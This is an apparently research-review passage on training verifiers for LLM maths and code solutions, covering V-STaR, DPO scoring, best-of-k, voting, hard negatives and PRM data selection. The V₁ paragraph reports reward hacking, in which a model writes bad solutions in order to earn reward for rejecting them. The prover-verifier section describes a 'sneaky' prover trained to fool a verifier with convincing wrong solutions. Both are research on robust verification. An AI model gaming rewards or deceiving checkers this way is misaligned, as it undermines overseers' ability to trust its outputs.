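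To reverse the likelihood ranking, training would have to overcome the initial gap of 10, which requires an r̂ margin above 1. If the initial gap were 40, the margin would have to exceed 4, but at a margin of 4 the pair's weight is only 0.018, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. A failed solution to which the reference model assigns a very high likelihood can therefore stop being a hard negative for the loss while remaining one for best-of-k.

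Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that this is common in chatbots. On common preference datasets, most models trained with DPO or similar methods gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in less than 60% of pairs, and DPO rarely corrected a ranking that the reference model had wrong. They also point out that length affects likelihood. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a correct solution that spells out more steps is at a disadvantage. The ratio in r̂ removes much of this effect, because the extra tokens lower both probabilities.

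For mathematics, the evidence leans towards using likelihood alone as the score, even though the reasoning above suggests that r̂ should be better. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tried both scores with DPO verifiers built as in V-STaR and picked better solutions with likelihood alone. They add that the V-STaR team had noticed something similar.

Two benchmarks for reward models show that the better score depends on the material. *RewardBench* (2024) compared likelihood alone with the likelihood ratio for 14 DPO models. Using likelihood alone lowered average accuracy for every model, by 4.5 to 18 points. Most of the loss was in safety and difficult chat questions, while accuracy in the reasoning category rose for 11 of the 14. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested DPO models trained on four preference datasets and found likelihood much worse. Its accuracy was 44.6% to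 54.4%, compared with 57.5% to 62.1% for the ratio and 50% for guessing. A large part of the reason is probably that the benchmark deliberately compares short responses with long ones.

Candidate solutions to one mathematics problem are more alike in length and style, and a fine-tuned generator is often more likely to write a correct solution than any particular wrong one. The probability it assigns to a solution is then useful evidence of correctness, but it misleads on problems where the generator is more likely to write a particular wrong solution than a correct one.

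Another way to avoid the mismatch is to train the same score that is used for ranking. *SimPO* (2024) does this for chatbots by replacing r̂ with the average log-likelihood per token, which needs no reference model. Its trained scores agreed with held-out preference labels more often than DPO's did.

### Measuring best-of-k without repeated draws

Earlier studies estimated best-of-k by drawing k solutions, letting the verifier choose one, and averaging over several repetitions. The result varies from one set of draws to the next. Hosseini and colleagues instead sample a larger set of N solutions, rank them all once, and calculate the average over every possible draw of k:

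Best-of-k = [ 1 / C(N, k) ] · Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) · αᵢ, summed from i = 0 to N − k

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The solutions are sorted from highest score to lowest, starting at i = 0, and αᵢ is 1 if solution i is correct and 0 if not. For solution i to rank first in a draw of k, the other k − 1 must come from the N − i − 1 solutions below it, which gives the term inside the sum. The reported accuracy is the average over the test set.

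In the ten-solution example from the start of this report, the correct solutions are at i = 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7. With k = 4 the sum is C(9, 3) + C(7, 3) + C(6, 3) + C(4, 3) = 143, and dividing by C(10, 4) = 210 gives the same 143/210 as before. With k = 1 the formula gives pass@1.

The formula holds only if no two solutions have the same score, but in the example the solutions at i = 4 and i = 5 both score 0.2, and only the second is correct. Swapping them would replace C(4, 3) = 4 with C(5, 3) = 10 and raise the result to 149/210, or 71%. Different long texts rarely have the same likelihood, so ties should matter little for V-STaR.

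Most of V-STaR's results use N = 128 and k = 64. The top-ranked solution therefore appears in exactly half of all draws and is selected whenever it appears. One of the top five is selected in 97% of draws. If the verifier ranks an incorrect solution first, it loses half of the credit for that problem, however well it ranks the other 127 solutions.

### What V-STaR achieved

Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA2 and its programming variant, CodeLLaMA. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. They trained on GSM8K for mathematics and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, for programming.

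V-STaR also tests the models on datasets they weren't trained on. It tests the GSM8K models on 150 problems from MATH, all from the easiest level and with plain numbers as answers, and the MBPP models on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks.

V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier self-training and verification methods in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. All the methods compared could use 48 samples per training problem. The 7-billion-parameter V-STaR beat the plain 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 (given eight worked examples) on GSM8K. On HumanEval, it came close to the 34-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA's score of 48%.

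The comparison with self-training is uneven because the self-trained generator submits a single solution while V-STaR chooses among 64, so part of the gain comes from having more attempts. The comparison with earlier verification is fairer because that system also chooses among 64 solutions. However, its generator is G_SFT, and only its verifier trains on the samples. V-STaR improves the generator as well, so its gain over that system isn't due to the verifier alone. V-STaR also beat a version with a single round of 48 samples, which isolates the effect of using multiple rounds.

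The MATH results are the least certain. With 150 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a small difference could be due to chance.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because models have far surpassed V-STaR's generators and benchmarks. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports 41.6% accuracy on GSM8K for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, which roughly indicates V-STaR's starting point. Within months of V-STaR, Zhang and colleagues reached 93.4% on GSM8K by adding a verifier to Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. By 2025 researchers were testing verifiers on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, where *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports 77% for an open 32-billion-parameter model with a verifier. V-STaR's method doesn't depend on its original generators or benchmarks, but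 gains of the same size may not carry over to a generator that makes few mistakes.

### Is DPO better than an ordinary outcome verifier?

Hosseini and colleagues also trained a 2021-style ORM on the same solutions as the single-round DPO verifier. On GSM8K, the ORM could not make effective use of more than four candidates, while best-of-k accuracy with the DPO verifier kept rising until about 16. On MBPP, the ORM fell behind the DPO verifier with more than 16 candidates. The DPO verifier's best-of-64 accuracy also rose sharply within the first 2,000 training updates.

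Both verifiers used LoRA, which may have hurt the ORM more. An ORM has to learn a new output, the correctness score, while a DPO verifier only has to adjust the reference model's likelihoods, which already rank solutions to some extent. The ORM that Cobbe and colleagues trained without LoRA in 2021 improved up to about 400 candidates, so ORMs don't always stop improving at four.

Later results don't support a general advantage for DPO either. Zhang and colleagues compared several types of verifier based on Google's Gemma models, tuning the training settings for each type separately. One type answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes". It performed about as well as an ORM or slightly better, and clearly better than a DPO verifier. This implies the ORM at least matched DPO, the reverse of the V-STaR result. Arian Hosseini, V-STaR's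 first author, was responsible for both the ORM and the DPO verifiers in this study, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

One difference that may have hurt DPO on GSM8K is that Gemini wrote the solutions, so the likelihood score was the probability a Gemma model assigned to another model's text. But DPO also did worse on two word-manipulation tasks, where the same small Gemma model wrote the solutions and was the starting point for the verifiers.

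Razin and colleagues offer a reason why DPO-style scores might be weaker. The score r̂ comes directly from the probabilities of specific tokens, so raising it for one solution may not affect, or can even lower, the score of another that makes the same argument in different words. A model with a separate scoring output uses its internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. In experiments with six models trained on chat preferences, the separate output was more accurate when test responses were paraphrases or translations, but the DPO-style score did as well or better on mathematics and code. In RM-Bench's comparison, DPO models scored with the reference model beat ordinary classifiers trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points.

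These results don't show which method is better. V-STaR's finding is best read as applying to small models trained with LoRA on their own solutions. The case for keeping failed solutions doesn't depend on that finding, because ORMs train on the same failures.

The DPO-style score can also be trained without pairs. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained the same log-ratio on outcome labels with several losses. It favours the ordinary classification loss, which takes one solution at a time and so can learn from problems where every sample is correct. The resulting verifiers beat the baselines on MATH. They could also score individual steps, because the log-ratio of a whole solution is the sum of the log-ratios of its parts.

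### Would majority voting do as well?

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier: the generator writes several solutions and the system submits the most common final answer. In V-STaR's tests on GSM8K, the verifier was far more effective than majority voting when each method had up to 64 candidate solutions. With more candidates, the verifier's lead began to shrink slightly.

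Voting fails when a generator makes the same mistake repeatedly. In one test problem, Wendi gives each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day, spread over three meals. She uses 15 cups for the first meal and 25 for the second, and the task is to find how many she needs for the third. The flock eats 60 cups a day, so the answer is 60 − 40 = 20. The most common answer was 2, from solutions that took the 40 cups already used and divided them by the number of chickens. V-STaR's verifier picked a solution that reached 20.

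Simple voting doesn't work for programming, because two correct programs are seldom identical. Where voting does apply, weighting votes by verifier scores may help, but Hosseini and colleagues gained nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped on MATH but made almost no difference on GSM8K, where accuracy was already above 93%.

Comparing the methods at equal numbers of candidates also favours the verifier, because it leaves out the computation needed for scoring. A verifier as large as the generator processes every token of every solution, which takes about as many arithmetic operations as writing the solution, though much less time because it can process the tokens in parallel. Best-of-32 therefore takes about as many operations as voting among 64 candidates. Ranking by r̂ instead of likelihood would add another pass through the reference model.

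### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A DPO verifier or an ORM produces a score without working through the problem. Zhang and colleagues also trained verifiers that first write a step-by-step check of the solution and then answer "Yes" or "No". The final score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 checks. These verifiers beat DPO verifiers and ORMs on both GSM8K and the word-manipulation tasks.

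One of their examples shows how writing out the reasoning helps a verifier with a hard negative. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix, plus $10 each for Hulu and Disney Plus, with 20% off those two for taking both. The task is to work out how much he saves. The wrong solution takes $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it counts $8 for the bundle instead of $16 and gets $42 instead of $34. An ORM scored this solution 0.999. The verifier that wrote out its reasoning identified that the solution had missed the word "each" and scored it 0.0015.

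The drawback is the extra computation. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a study that Hosseini co-led, compared this kind of verifier with majority voting at equal computation. If a written check is twice as long as a solution, generating one solution and 32 checks takes as much computation as generating 65 solutions. On MATH, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the verifier needed 8 times the computation to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. It helped most on the hardest problems. Singhi and colleagues recommend voting for most practical computing budgets.

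A system can use less compute by checking fewer solutions. The system in *Calibrated Reasoning* scores two candidates and generates more only if the verifier rejects both. With few candidates, it was more accurate than voting, and it scored 77% on AIME with three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

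## Do the failures get harder from round to round, and does the verifier gain?

V-STaR collects its training solutions over three rounds, each time from a retrained generator. Hosseini and colleagues expect the better generators to give the verifier harder negatives, which could happen for two separate reasons.

A better generator may make subtler mistakes on the same problem. On the Andy problem, a weak generator might work out 140 − 50 as 80. A better one rarely does that, so a larger share of its failures are misreadings like the solution ending in 90.

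The new failures may also come from harder problems. Once the generator solves a problem every time, that problem yields no more negatives, and the problems it still gets wrong supply a growing share.

Suppose there are two training problems, A and B, and the generator writes 16 solutions to each in every round. The table counts the pairs within each round, with the written solution as one extra correct solution.

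| Round | A: correct samples | A: pairs | B: correct samples | B: pairs | A's share of the new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 × 8 = 72 | 0 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 82% |
| 2 | 14 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 2 | 3 × 14 = 42 | 42% |
| 3 | 16 | 17 × 0 = 0 | 6 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 0% |

By the third round, all the new pairs come from problem B. But V-STaR trains its final verifier on the solutions from all rounds, and the mix of pairs in that pool changes more slowly. After three rounds, problem A has 39 correct and 10 incorrect solutions, which can form 390 pairs. Problem B has 9 correct and 40 incorrect, which can form 360, so 52% of the pairs still come from A. About 61% of all pairs contain a failure from the first round, and only 12% contain one from the third.

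By comparison, a single round of 48 samples from the first generator would, at the same success rates, solve A 24 times and B never. That allows 25 × 24 = 600 pairs for A and 48 for B, so A's share is 93%. The single round also produces more failures, 72 instead of 50, but no correct solution to B in the generator's own style, so the verifier could still judge solutions to that problem by style. Several rounds may therefore help partly because hard problems gain new positives, even if the negatives are no harder than before.

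### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

A pair of correct and incorrect solutions gets harder for the verifier when the margin between their scores shrinks. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that subtler mistakes shrink it by raising the incorrect solution's score, and harder problems shrink it by lowering the correct solution's score.

They had 15 models judge solutions written by the same models, including solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems. Each verifier wrote out a check and then gave a verdict. One of them, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For this comparison the team used only problems on which every generator had failed at least once, so the difference can't come from the stronger generators failing on a harder set of problems.

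In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A separate model that they had search for surface-level errors found fewer in the stronger generators' solutions. *Hard2Verify* reports a similar pattern on olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in those by the other two.

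On harder problems, the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected correct solutions more often, but they did not get consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, a verifier without access to the answer rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. One cause is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

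V-STaR's verifier writes no solutions, so it can't fail in quite this way. But it ranks solutions by likelihood, and a model that rarely solves a problem probably gives that problem's correct solutions a low likelihood. As training shifts towards harder problems, the verifier may therefore learn more about recognising correct solutions than about catching mistakes.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to V-STaR. First, the 15 models range from 2 to 72 billion parameters (apart from GPT-4o, whose size is not public), and a weak and a strong model differ far more than the same generator does between two rounds. Second, wrong answer keys may explain some of the trend. If 1% of the keys are wrong and a strong generator truly fails on 2% of problems, about a third of its apparent failures are correct solutions, and a verifier that accepts them is marked wrong. For a generator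 that truly fails on 40% of problems, the share is about 1.5%.

A fixed verifier tends to add less as the generator improves. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard solutions it judged wrong, weak and mid-strength generators gained the most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering narrowed the gap between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5. A verifier trained alongside a generator may therefore have to improve just to remain as useful.

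Failures can also get easier. *V₁* (2026) describes how this can happen when one model is trained as both generator and verifier and rewarded in each role. If its verifier training includes pairs in which both solutions are incorrect, the model can earn reward by writing empty or obviously wrong solutions and then correctly rejecting them. V-STaR's generator has no such incentive, because it learns only from correct solutions and the verifier's scores aren't used to train it.

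### Three rounds against one

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether several rounds help by comparing two versions of V-STaR that used the same number of samples. One drew 48 solutions per problem in a single round, and the other drew 16 in each of three rounds. The three-round version had higher best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K and MBPP. It also did better on the MATH problems and HumanEval with both model sizes. The team concluded that collecting solutions over several rounds gives the verifier better training data.

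The comparison alone can't show whether the verifier improved, because the two versions also have different generators. Best-of-k accuracy at different values of k gives a clue. At k = 1 the verifier has only one solution to choose, so any lead is due to the generator. A much better verifier should widen the lead as k grows, but Hosseini and colleagues describe the gap as consistent. If it is about as wide at k = 1 as at k = 64, the better generator may account for most of it. The verifier could still have improved without widening the lead, because a better generator leaves it fewer failures to correct.

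On MBPP, by contrast, successive verifiers brought larger gains than successive generators. A fourth round of both added only 0.3 percentage points, or one or two of the 500 test problems. Some levelling off is expected on a fixed set of training problems, because as the generator changes less from round to round, its new failures look more like the ones already in the pool.

Even if the later verifiers are better, harder negatives may not be the cause. Each round also enlarges the training pool and adds correct solutions, including the first ones for some hard problems. Hosseini and colleagues didn't measure hardness directly. A simple way would be to have the first round's verifier score failures from the third round and count how many it ranks above a correct solution to the same problem. If the failures did get harder, it should make this mistake more often on third-round failures than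 on first-round failures it didn't train on.

A full test would train one verifier on each round's failures and have them all rank the same set of solutions. The verifiers would start from the same model and train on the same positives and the same number of pairs, so that only the negatives differed. Using only problems that yield failures in every round would separate the effect of subtler mistakes from the shift towards harder problems. The ranked set should include solutions from both an early and a late generator, because a verifier might get better at rejecting the late generator's mistakes but worse at rejecting the early generator's cruder ones.

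### Verifiers from four rounds with one generator

The closest thing to this test is in *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its system builds solutions by tree search, trying several possible next steps, following them to a final answer and returning to the promising ones. The verifier scores individual steps. It learns from pairs of steps with the same pairwise logistic loss as before, and the search labels the steps based on how often each one leads to a correct answer. Over four rounds, the team retrained both the generator and the verifier on solutions to 747,000 problems.

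They then combined each round's verifier with the first round's generator. The table gives the accuracy in percent on 500 problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and AIME 2024.

| Verifier | MATH | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass@1) | 69.6 | 34.7 | 3.3 |
| Round 1 | 75.2 | 35.7 | 10.0 |
| Round 2 | 84.1 | 52.7 | 26.7 |
| Round 3 | 85.2 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| Round 4 | 87.0 | 61.5 | 43.3 |

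The generator is the same throughout, so it can't explain these gains. But most of the gain on MATH comes between the first two rounds, and it can be explained by how the first round's data was produced. That round used fewer search attempts per problem, which Guan and colleagues say made the step labels unreliable, and its solutions came from a different model, with 236 billion parameters. The later gains on MATH are small enough that some could be due to chance, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The rise on OlympiadBench from round 2 to round 4 is more convincing.

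Several things besides the negatives changed in those later rounds. Each verifier started as a copy of its own round's generator, so later verifiers had a better starting point. The verifier also guides the search, so the four verifiers didn't choose from the same candidates. The experiment is good evidence that verifiers can improve over several rounds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of harder failures.

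In Guan and colleagues' data, the training problems get harder from round to round. The share of olympiad-level problems with at least one correct solution rose from 21% in the first round to 81% in the fourth, partly because the team searched much longer on unsolved problems in the last round. The verifier trains only on problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, which means many olympiad problems could contribute only in later rounds. Bad data eventually limits this process. The team checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

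The results also give a rough estimate of how much the verifier and the generator each contribute. On MATH, replacing the first verifier with the fourth raises accuracy by 11.8 points, and then replacing the first generator with the fourth raises it by another 2.4, to 89.4%. This agrees with V-STaR's result on MBPP that successive verifiers add more than successive generators. The estimate might change if the generator were replaced first, but Guan and colleagues don't report that combination.

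### What happens when one model stops learning

Freezing the generator is another way to test whether a verifier needs new failures. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a generator and a verifier in alternation by reinforcement learning, includes such an experiment. The task is last-letter concatenation, which means joining the last letters of the words in a list. Both models start from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

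When the generator was frozen, the verifier improved at first but soon plateaued. When the verifier was frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 training steps, because part of its reward came from the verifier's inaccurate judgements of its reasoning. It improved once the reward depended more on the final answer, but ended up worse than a generator trained by plain reinforcement learning without a verifier. The generator and the verifier each did best when both kept learning.

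We would expect the verifier to plateau if it had run out of new mistakes to learn from. *RL Tango* attributes the plateau to a lack of richer and more varied solutions, which is a broader explanation than a lack of harder negatives. Last-letter concatenation also allows only a few kinds of mistake, so a verifier might quickly learn all the ones the frozen generator makes.

The scores aren't fully comparable either. Even the frozen verifier's scores drifted during training, because the generator was changing and so were the solutions it produced. The verifier trained with a frozen generator and the one trained with a changing generator therefore judged different solutions. A fair comparison would have both judge the same ones.

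Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, measured what happens to a verifier that stops learning while the generator continues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, using a verifier whose score is the same kind of log-ratio as V-STaR's r̂. During training, they paired correct and incorrect solutions and checked how accurately the verifier told them apart. A frozen verifier's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while verifiers that kept training on the generator's latest solutions became more accurate.

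This is fairly direct evidence that a generator's new solutions become harder for an old verifier to judge, and that retraining the verifier can more than make up for it. But the generator was also being trained to score well with the verifier, which favored solutions that the verifier overrated. V-STaR's generator isn't trained this way, so its failures probably become harder more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* points out that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of solutions, which may understate how often a verifier accepts incorrect solutions from a generator in training.

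### Does a verifier transfer to another generator's mistakes?

A verifier that learns only the patterns of one generator may be of little use with another, or even with a later version of the same one. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* with agents that repair software bugs. Their verifier is a test that the agent writes for a proposed repair, and the repair is accepted if it passes. They used reinforcement learning to train the agent to write tests that wrong repairs fail. The wrong repairs were mostly altered versions of the agent's own repairs, together with its other failed attempts at the same bug.

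They then measured how many wrong repairs from different sources the tests rejected. Every version of the agent was evaluated on the same repairs, which were for bugs outside the training set.

| Source of the wrong repairs | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of alteration used in training | 72% | 91% |
| Kinds of alteration not used in training | 64% | 84% |
| Alterations by a model not used in training | 58% | 79% |
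| Real failures of other systems | 51% | 74% |

The trained agent's rejection rate falls from 91% on the familiar alterations to 74% on the real failures of other systems, probably because the real failures are harder to catch. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing distance from the agent's training data, but the untrained agent, which never saw any of the alterations, declines by 21 points, slightly more than the trained agent's 17. Training raised the rejection rate by 19 points on the familiar alterations and by 23 on the real failures, so the benefit seems to have transferred in full. The trained agent's tests also accepted 78% of the correct repairs in the last group, so they weren't rejecting everything.

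The team also tested each generator with each verifier. Replacing the untrained verifier with the trained one raised the share of bugs fixed from 31.9% to 36.5% with the untrained generator, and from 38.5% to 43.0% with the trained one, so the trained verifier helped about as much with the better generator. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers help less as generators improve, but they compared models that differed much more in ability.

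Other results suggest that it matters which model wrote the solution. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), verifiers judged six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. Verifiers were consistently more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves. This held after the analysis controlled for how readily each verifier accepted wrong answers and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. Familiarity can also affect judgements of correct work. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

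V-STaR's verifier starts from the same base model as its generator, so before training it probably fails to recognize some of the generator's mistakes. If so, that generator's failures are the most useful ones to train it on. Cui and colleagues' results fit this. They compared a verifier first trained on 500,000 solutions by other models with one that started as a copy of the generator, without that earlier training. The copy led to a better generator, and the team suspects that the other models' solutions were too different from the generator's own.

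The kind of verifier may explain why transfer worked in one case but not the other. Mohsin and colleagues' tests run the repaired program, so the result depends on how the program behaves, regardless of who wrote it. Cui and colleagues' score, like r̂, also depends on the wording.

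## Can hard negatives be selected or produced on purpose?

V-STaR gets harder negatives only when its generator improves. Researchers have tried to get them more directly, either by sampling a very large number of solutions and keeping the incorrect ones that the current verifier rates highest, or by training a model to write convincing mistakes.

### Selecting the failures that look right

Lightman and colleagues selected hard negatives because their labels were expensive. People judged each solution step by step, up to the first wrong step, and judging an obviously bad solution was of little use. The team therefore showed them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the team's best PRM rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. If the answer key is right, the PRM has misjudged at least one step in every such solution.

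The team collected most of the data in ten stages. In each stage, a generator based on GPT-4 wrote several solutions per problem, the current PRM ranked them, and labellers judged the top-ranked wrong ones. The team then retrained the PRM on all the labels so far. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer, but 73.1% of the steps are correct.

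This mix suits a PRM, which sees plenty of correct and incorrect steps, but not an ORM, which could be right about 86% of the time by labeling every solution wrong. An ORM might also learn to treat a convincing solution as a bad sign, since nearly all the convincing solutions in the set are wrong. Lightman and colleagues considered it problematic to train an ORM on this data alone. Mixing in randomly drawn solutions brought no improvement, so they settled on using 100 random solutions per problem instead.

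When choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems. It beat both the ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and voting 61.3%. But the two verifiers were trained on different solutions with different kinds of label, so we can't tell from these results how much the selection contributed.

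### A controlled test of selection

Repeating the human labelling without selection would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their finished PRM as the labeller for much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. The test had four steps.

1. Train a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem.
2. Score 1,000 solutions per problem with the selector.
3. Choose a fixed number of them for each problem. The highest-rated wrong-answer solutions make up 80%, and the highest-rated of all the remaining solutions, right or wrong, make up 20%.
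4. Label the chosen solutions with the large PRM, and train a new PRM on them.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling selected solutions is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. They based the estimate on the slopes of two fitted lines. The largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below its line. They think this is because 200 is a fifth of the pool, so they were no longer selecting very strictly and the solutions lacked variety.

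A selector trained on so little data should soon be out of date, so the team tried retraining it on all the labels collected so far. This became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help but had no concrete evidence. They also used a retrained PRM at each stage of the human labelling, but made no comparison that could show whether retraining helped. In text retrieval, by contrast, Zhan and colleagues got steady gains by refreshing the hard negatives at every training step.

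The factor of 2.6 applies only to the number of labels. For a verifier trained on outcome labels, a program can label the solutions with little effort, and most of the computation goes into writing them and training on them. Selecting from 1,000 solutions per problem requires writing about 20 times as many as V-STaR, which samples 48. The extra sampling makes most sense when convincing failures are very rare. At the rate of one in 10,000 considered earlier, 1,000 samples for each of 7,500 problems would contain about 750 convincing failures, compared with about 12 if only 16 solutions were sampled per problem.

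### Selecting by uncertainty

Lightman and colleagues needed an answer key to know which highly rated solutions were wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) select solutions without one in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. Their PRM has many scoring outputs on top of one shared model, and each output gives its own probability that a step is correct. A large reasoning model labels a solution if the PRM's prediction is uncertain for any step up to the first one it classifies as wrong. In their best setting, a prediction counts as uncertain if the average probability is between 5% and 95%, or if the outputs' probabilities differ by more than a small threshold.

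On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this selection method matched training on the full pool while using half the labels. The test was ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution. With the same number of labels, selection beat random choice by 3.3 points. The team chose the thresholds by trying 12 combinations on the same benchmark, which inflates the best one's score, but most of the other combinations also beat random choice.

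They then applied the method to more than a million unlabelled solutions and kept about 60%. The resulting PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench. It beat the best earlier PRM of its size by 0.7 points at an estimated 20% of the labelling cost, and another by 1.5 points at an estimated 6%.

Selecting solutions by uncertainty gives a different set from selecting convincing failures. If every output gives a wrong step a 98% chance of being correct, the method skips the solution, even though this kind of failure can make best-of-k choose a wrong solution. The method mainly avoids labelling solutions that the PRM already scores correctly.

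Selection can also concentrate labelling errors, as it did in retrieval. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a set of 565,000 solutions to problems with images. To label the steps, a model continued each solution 16 times from every step, and a step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. A step with only one success in 16 may well be a mistake that the continuation happened to repair.

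Li and colleagues trained PRMs on different quarters of this data and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a PRM finds with the share of its flagged errors that are real.

| Training data | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All solutions | 65.1 |
| Random quarter | 63.4 |
| Quarter with the fewest successful continuations | 64.2 |
| Quarter favouring solutions with both correct and wrong steps | 64.7 |
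| Quarter with mixed steps and reliable positive labels | 65.5 |

The quarter of the data with the fewest successful continuations contains over three times as many wrong steps as the random quarter, and it did better than that quarter. It did worse than the quarters that also had more trustworthy positives, but the selected quarters differ by about a point, so their exact order is uncertain. With the last selection rule, a tenth of the data matched the full set, though a second model needed a quarter. The "fewest successes" rule also measures how hard it is to continue from a step, which isn't the same as how convincing the step is to the verifier.

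### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

A selector can only find failures that the generator already makes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce hard negatives. Their main aim was to make a strong model's solutions easy to check, on the theory that a solution is easy to check if the verifier accepts it and rejects wrong solutions that look similar.

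The game has a verifier and a larger model called the prover, both from the GPT-4 family. The prompt gives the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. In either role, it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the solutions should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. The prover and the verifier train on separate halves of a set of GSM8K problems and about 100,000 synthetic ones.

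In each round, the team first trains a new verifier on pairs of solutions, using a pairwise logistic loss like V-STaR's. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers correct and incorrect. The team then trains the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's training data carries over.

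For a solution z, the prover's reward is

R(z) = a · (V(z) − V̄) if V(z) > V̄, and −1 otherwise

V(z) is the verifier's score, and V̄ is the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The factor a is +1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. In the sneaky role, a solution that puts the market 90 metres from Andy's house gets a high reward if its score is far above average. A clumsy wrong solution that scores below average gets −1, and a correct solution with a high score also loses reward.

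### Do the verifiers become harder to fool?

Over the rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. This might reflect interference between the two roles, which share one set of weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attackers kept succeeding until the last of the five rounds.

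This is good evidence that training on an adversary's mistakes makes a verifier more resistant to that kind of attack, with two qualifications. First, the team chose how much data to include from each round by checking whether robustness rose over the rounds, so tuning may have contributed to the result. It isn't the whole explanation, because they tuned the setting on one verifier size and reused it for the others. Second, they tested only a few attacks, and a different one might still succeed.

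The verifiers' accuracy at picking correct solutions also rose over the rounds. The team gave each verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the same round's helpful prover and measured how often it ranked a correct one first. But the helpful prover's training rewards solutions that are easy to judge, so later verifiers may have had an easier task.

The results depended on the relative size of the two models. Training became unstable and the prover wrote degenerate text when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover similar to the verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

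### What happens to human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Training a prover only to get right answers raised its accuracy, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct, though less often than those of the prover trained only for right answers.

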